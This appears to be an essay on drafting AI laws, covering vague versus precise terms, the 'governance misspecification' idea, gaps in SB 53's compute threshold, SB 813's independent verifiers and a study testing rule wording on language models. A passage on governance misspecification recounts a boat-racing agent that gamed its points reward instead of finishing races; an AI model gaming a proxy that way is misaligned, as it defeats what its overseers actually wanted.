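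Precise wording, however, can be just as useful to someone trying to avoid a law. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties, but its detailed definitions excluded music copied from a computer's hard drive. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, and lost. The appeals court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but found the text too clear to read any other way.

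### The case for open terms

Vague terms can cover risks that nobody foresaw. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade", and courts have applied those words to industries that didn't exist when Congress wrote them. A duty to maintain "reasonable safeguards" could cover an unexpected danger from AI in the same way. But courts have worked out what the Sherman Act means over more than a century of lawsuits, and a company that wants to prevent the first AI catastrophe can't wait that long to learn which safeguards are reasonable.

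Open terms are also harder to design around. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they didn't count as being in orbit. A ban on "threatening other states from space" would have been harder to evade this way. But it would have been easier to evade by argument, because a government or company bound by an open term can adopt a convenient interpretation. For example, OpenAI maintained, without changing GPT-5.3-Codex, that its own framework required no misalignment safeguards for the model.

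The greatest advantage of open terms may be that they go out of date more slowly. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. The government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, from 195 million operations per second to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept using the same measure until 2006. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the view that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking.

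Broad wording can last longer than precise wording, but it can also come to cover conduct its drafters never considered. In 1998 Congress banned any "technology" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said it targeted "black boxes", meaning physical devices for piracy. Pirates used software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and to web links leading to it. This raised free speech questions that Congress hadn't anticipated.

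### Governance misspecification

The cost comparison based on Kaplow assumes that a rule, once written, requires the right thing. LawAI uses the term **governance misspecification** for cases where the rule doesn't. Lawmakers often can't write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to identify or measure. The law is misspecified if following the proxy no longer achieves the purpose.

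LawAI borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, because that was easier to program. The agent learned to score more by circling in one place and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the course. A law's purpose corresponds to winning the race, and its text corresponds to the points system. The law's effects, once people have interpreted and enforced it, correspond to what the agent did.

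Misspecification differs from vagueness, because a rule can be clear and still miss its purpose. Suppose Hart's ban on vehicles in the park exists only to protect visitors from diesel fumes. An electric car is clearly a vehicle, so the rule bans it even though it emits no diesel fumes. This makes the rule *over-inclusive*. If the purpose is instead to keep out loud music, the rule is *under-inclusive*, because it doesn't ban portable speakers.

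Nevada made this kind of mistake in 2011, when it passed America's first law on driverless cars. Its definition of an "autonomous vehicle" also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write a better definition. That error was visible almost at once, but a proxy that works at first and fails later is harder to catch because the text of the law hasn't changed.

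### What the 10^26 threshold leaves out

California uses computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for the danger it poses. Its threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The most capable models at the time had used no more than about half that amount, so nobody knew what a model above the threshold could do. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

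Three cases show how the number can go wrong. The figures in them are invented.

| Case | Operations SB 53 counts | Frontier model? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel company spends 10^22 operations adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Too much |
| A developer spends 4 × 10^24 operations training a small model to imitate one that took 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | No | Too little, if the small model is as dangerous |
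| A new training method achieves with 5 × 10^25 operations what used to take 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Too little |

The travel company in Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might fine-tune it, meaning train it further, for customer service. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training together with that used in any later modification, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative. Airbnb would therefore have a frontier model although it contributed only one twenty-thousandth of the computation. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it might have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks from a customer-service chatbot.

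The company would have a good argument that it still isn't a "frontier developer". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The travel company used almost none. The state could reply that the threshold counts the computing power used in the original training, whoever did it. The company's reading seems slightly stronger, because the words about what a person has used would otherwise add very little.

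But under that reading, Curl warns, AI application companies could avoid the law by fine-tuning powerful open-weight models, even if the results were close to the frontier. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which would have excluded Airbnb and included a developer that did a lot of further training. Curl would count all the computation but cover only companies with a "substantial AI development business". That would exclude Airbnb but add another vague term.

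The small model in the second row was made by distillation. SB 53 doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model towards the smaller one's total. A developer that built both must still cover the larger model in its framework, but doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one or report incidents involving it. A rival that built the small model from the larger one's answers may have no duties at all. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them. Counting the larger model's computation would close this gap, but the law would then also cover a tiny distilled model that can only summarise emails.

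LawAI expects any compute threshold to miss some models it should cover and cover some it shouldn't soon after it takes effect. More efficient training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford 10^26 operations, so the threshold also covers ordinary models that are no longer near the frontier. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

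SB 1047's drafters tried to address both halves of this problem, but in different drafts. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have included efficient models that reached that level with less computing power. The final version dropped that test and excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. This would have exempted ordinary models that were cheap to train, along with any dangerous ones below the same threshold.

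A definition based on capabilities would follow the danger more closely, and Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one. However, a developer can usually measure a model's capabilities only after training it, which is too late for duties that apply during training. Measuring risk directly is even harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models themselves, partly because it doubts that a regulator could keep model-based triggers up to date. A company-based law would avoid disputes about distillation within one firm, but it could miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

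In comments on California's frontier policy report, LawAI (2025) suggested judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and can adapt. The compute threshold does well only on clarity. LawAI still calls it an excellent first filter, with capability tests as a complement, which seems sensible. But when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition, the statute directs it to prefer tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and those criteria favour computing power over capabilities.

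### Drafting devices and their side effects

Drafters can make some parts of a law more precise than others. They have several devices for dealing with particular failures, but each device can cause a new failure.

| Device | Failure it prevents | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | A developer decides for itself that nothing reportable happened | Developers stay just outside the trigger, or report trivial events |
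| Definition an agency may update | The definition becomes outdated | The agency goes too far, or lacks the expertise to act |
| Deadline with a default | Agency inaction leaves a duty undefined | Whoever likes the default has a reason to delay the agency |
| Purpose clause | A judge follows the wording against its aim | The stated purposes conflict |
| Explicit burden of proof | A case fails because the other side holds the evidence | An honest company can't obtain the proof it needs |
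| Safe harbour | Fear of lawsuits makes companies overcautious | Companies do the minimum that earns protection |
| Near-miss reporting | Officials learn of a danger only after someone is hurt | Companies hide mistakes, or bury officials in reports |
| Independent verification | A developer assesses its own compliance | Verifiers compete by being lenient |

Even a numerical test can depend on the developer's judgment. SB 1047 measured training costs "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so each company would have estimated the figure that determined whether it was covered. Observable triggers, such as the theft of model weights in LawAI's proposed fix for SB 53, leave less room for the developer's judgment. They work best for events that developers don't want, because a company can't easily shape such an event to fall outside the law's definition.

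US chip controls show why an agency's power to update a definition matters. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned the modified chips too, under a rule that took effect in less than a week. Congress would probably have taken more than a year to make the same change.

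Critics of such powers worry that an agency will extend a law far beyond what legislators intended. LawAI suggests regular reviews, set procedures and limits on what the agency may change. But limits can also block useful changes. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the number of operations but not replace computing power with another measure, so the agency could have done little if the measure itself had failed, as it did for supercomputers. A federal statute would also have to name the term the agency may define, since courts infer fewer such powers after *Loper Bright*.

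If SB 1047's agency had missed its deadline of 1 January 2027, the law would have kept working because the statute's original thresholds would have stayed in force until the agency acted. Companies will press for a new regulation if such a default is strict, but they will gain from every month of delay if it is lenient.

Legislators can use a purpose clause to tell judges how to read the rest of a law. LawAI argues that even judges who normally stick to a law's text must interpret the law by its purpose if the text tells them to, but concedes there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. They work poorly if legislators had more than one purpose. In SB 53's findings, the legislature called for tracking serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose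 catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed" then. The maker of a distilled model could quote this to argue that the legislature knew about the gap and left it open.

In a suit under SB 53, the state would ordinarily have to prove that a model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, even though the developer has the records. The legislature could instead make the developer prove that its model fell below the threshold. That would be fair to a company that trained its model from scratch, but not to one that fine-tuned Qwen, because Alibaba holds the records of Qwen's original training. The burden should therefore fall only on whoever ran the original training.

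A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions. SB 53 allows California to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then comply with the state rule by following the federal one, but breaking the federal rule also becomes a violation of state law. This is a fairly low-risk use of a safe harbour because it removes duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard, as long as officials interpret "substantially equivalent" strictly.

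Aviation encourages reports of near misses by offering limited protection from penalties. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. SB 53 requires few reports of near misses and offers no such waiver. A similar waiver could make AI developers more candid, but California would have to prevent careless companies from escaping penalties simply by reporting their violations.

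### Independent verification under SB 813

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, originally gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) shows that by May 2025 the bill instead presumed that the developer had used reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

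The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the next major version, which would instead have had a seven-member state commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the plan because technical requirements in a statute risk becoming obsolete before they take effect. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulations.

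The legislature then dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose their own benchmarks and methods. The organizations may charge developers market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. The act has no fallback if the agency misses its deadline, so nobody could then earn the designation.

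SB 813 therefore defines who is qualified to measure safety but not how much safety is enough. This helps when methods change quickly, because a verifier can adopt a better test without waiting for the legislature. The approach also addresses a problem trade groups had raised with legislators, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

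The ban on result-based fees won't remove every incentive for verifiers to be lenient. Suppose two verifiers charge the same price, but one approves 90% of the models it examines and the other 60%. Developers will tend to choose the more lenient verifier, and because verification is voluntary, they can also choose neither. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

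If someone harmed by an AI system sues, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much better for injured people than immunity and still gives a careful developer some reason to pay for an audit. The strength of that incentive depends on judges and juries, who may learn to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones.

Verifiers' tests can also stop measuring what they should. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures get worse once people optimise for them, so overseers need ways to notice when their tests are failing. SB 813 requires verifiers to report on their methods every year, which should help. The agency's duty to review its criteria is weaker, because July amendments replaced "at least annually" with "regularly".

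### Testing a clause for disagreement

Drafters could also find unclear wording by testing it on many readers before a vote. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) did something similar with rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, then asked five open-weight language models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

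They measured the disagreement using entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the readers answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. If one of 12 readers dissents, it is about 0.41.

He and colleagues first left the rules' wording unchanged and told the models how to interpret them, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. One was a narrow reading that keeps to the text, and another was a broad reading that follows its purpose. They tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Models without instructions disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. This gives some support to clauses that tell judges how to interpret a law, although the benefit varied a lot from rule to rule.

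They then rewrote five rules that had divided a single model when it applied the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wording and kept the versions that reduced disagreement. In one variant it also lost points for straying far from the original text. The best versions scored as follows on the 5,000 conversations:

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
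| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
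| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For each of these versions, most of the seven people who compared the old and new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. A legislator might disagree about the first row. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so readers who disagreed about the original rule can all accept the recipe under the new one. Some of the extra agreement probably came from weakening the duty, which in a bill would be a policy change rather than a clarification.

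Legislative staff could adapt the method by writing a few hundred imaginary incidents and asking models which ones a clause covers under different interpretive strategies. Staff could then clarify the clause where the models disagree. The study doesn't establish that this would predict court rulings. It tested short rules one at a time, whereas statutes have definitions, exceptions and cross-references that affect one another. The models also had no stake in the answer, whereas a company's lawyers look for the reading that helps their client. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 12 strategies somewhat arbitrarily and that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that the agreed reading is the one the rule's author intended.

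Applied to SB 53, such a test would probably have flagged "materially increased catastrophic risk" but found almost no disagreement about "death or bodily injury". Yet the second phrase, though clear, did more to exclude the Hugging Face attack. To catch that kind of mistake, drafters would have to list the incidents they want reported before running the test, then compare the models' answers with that list.
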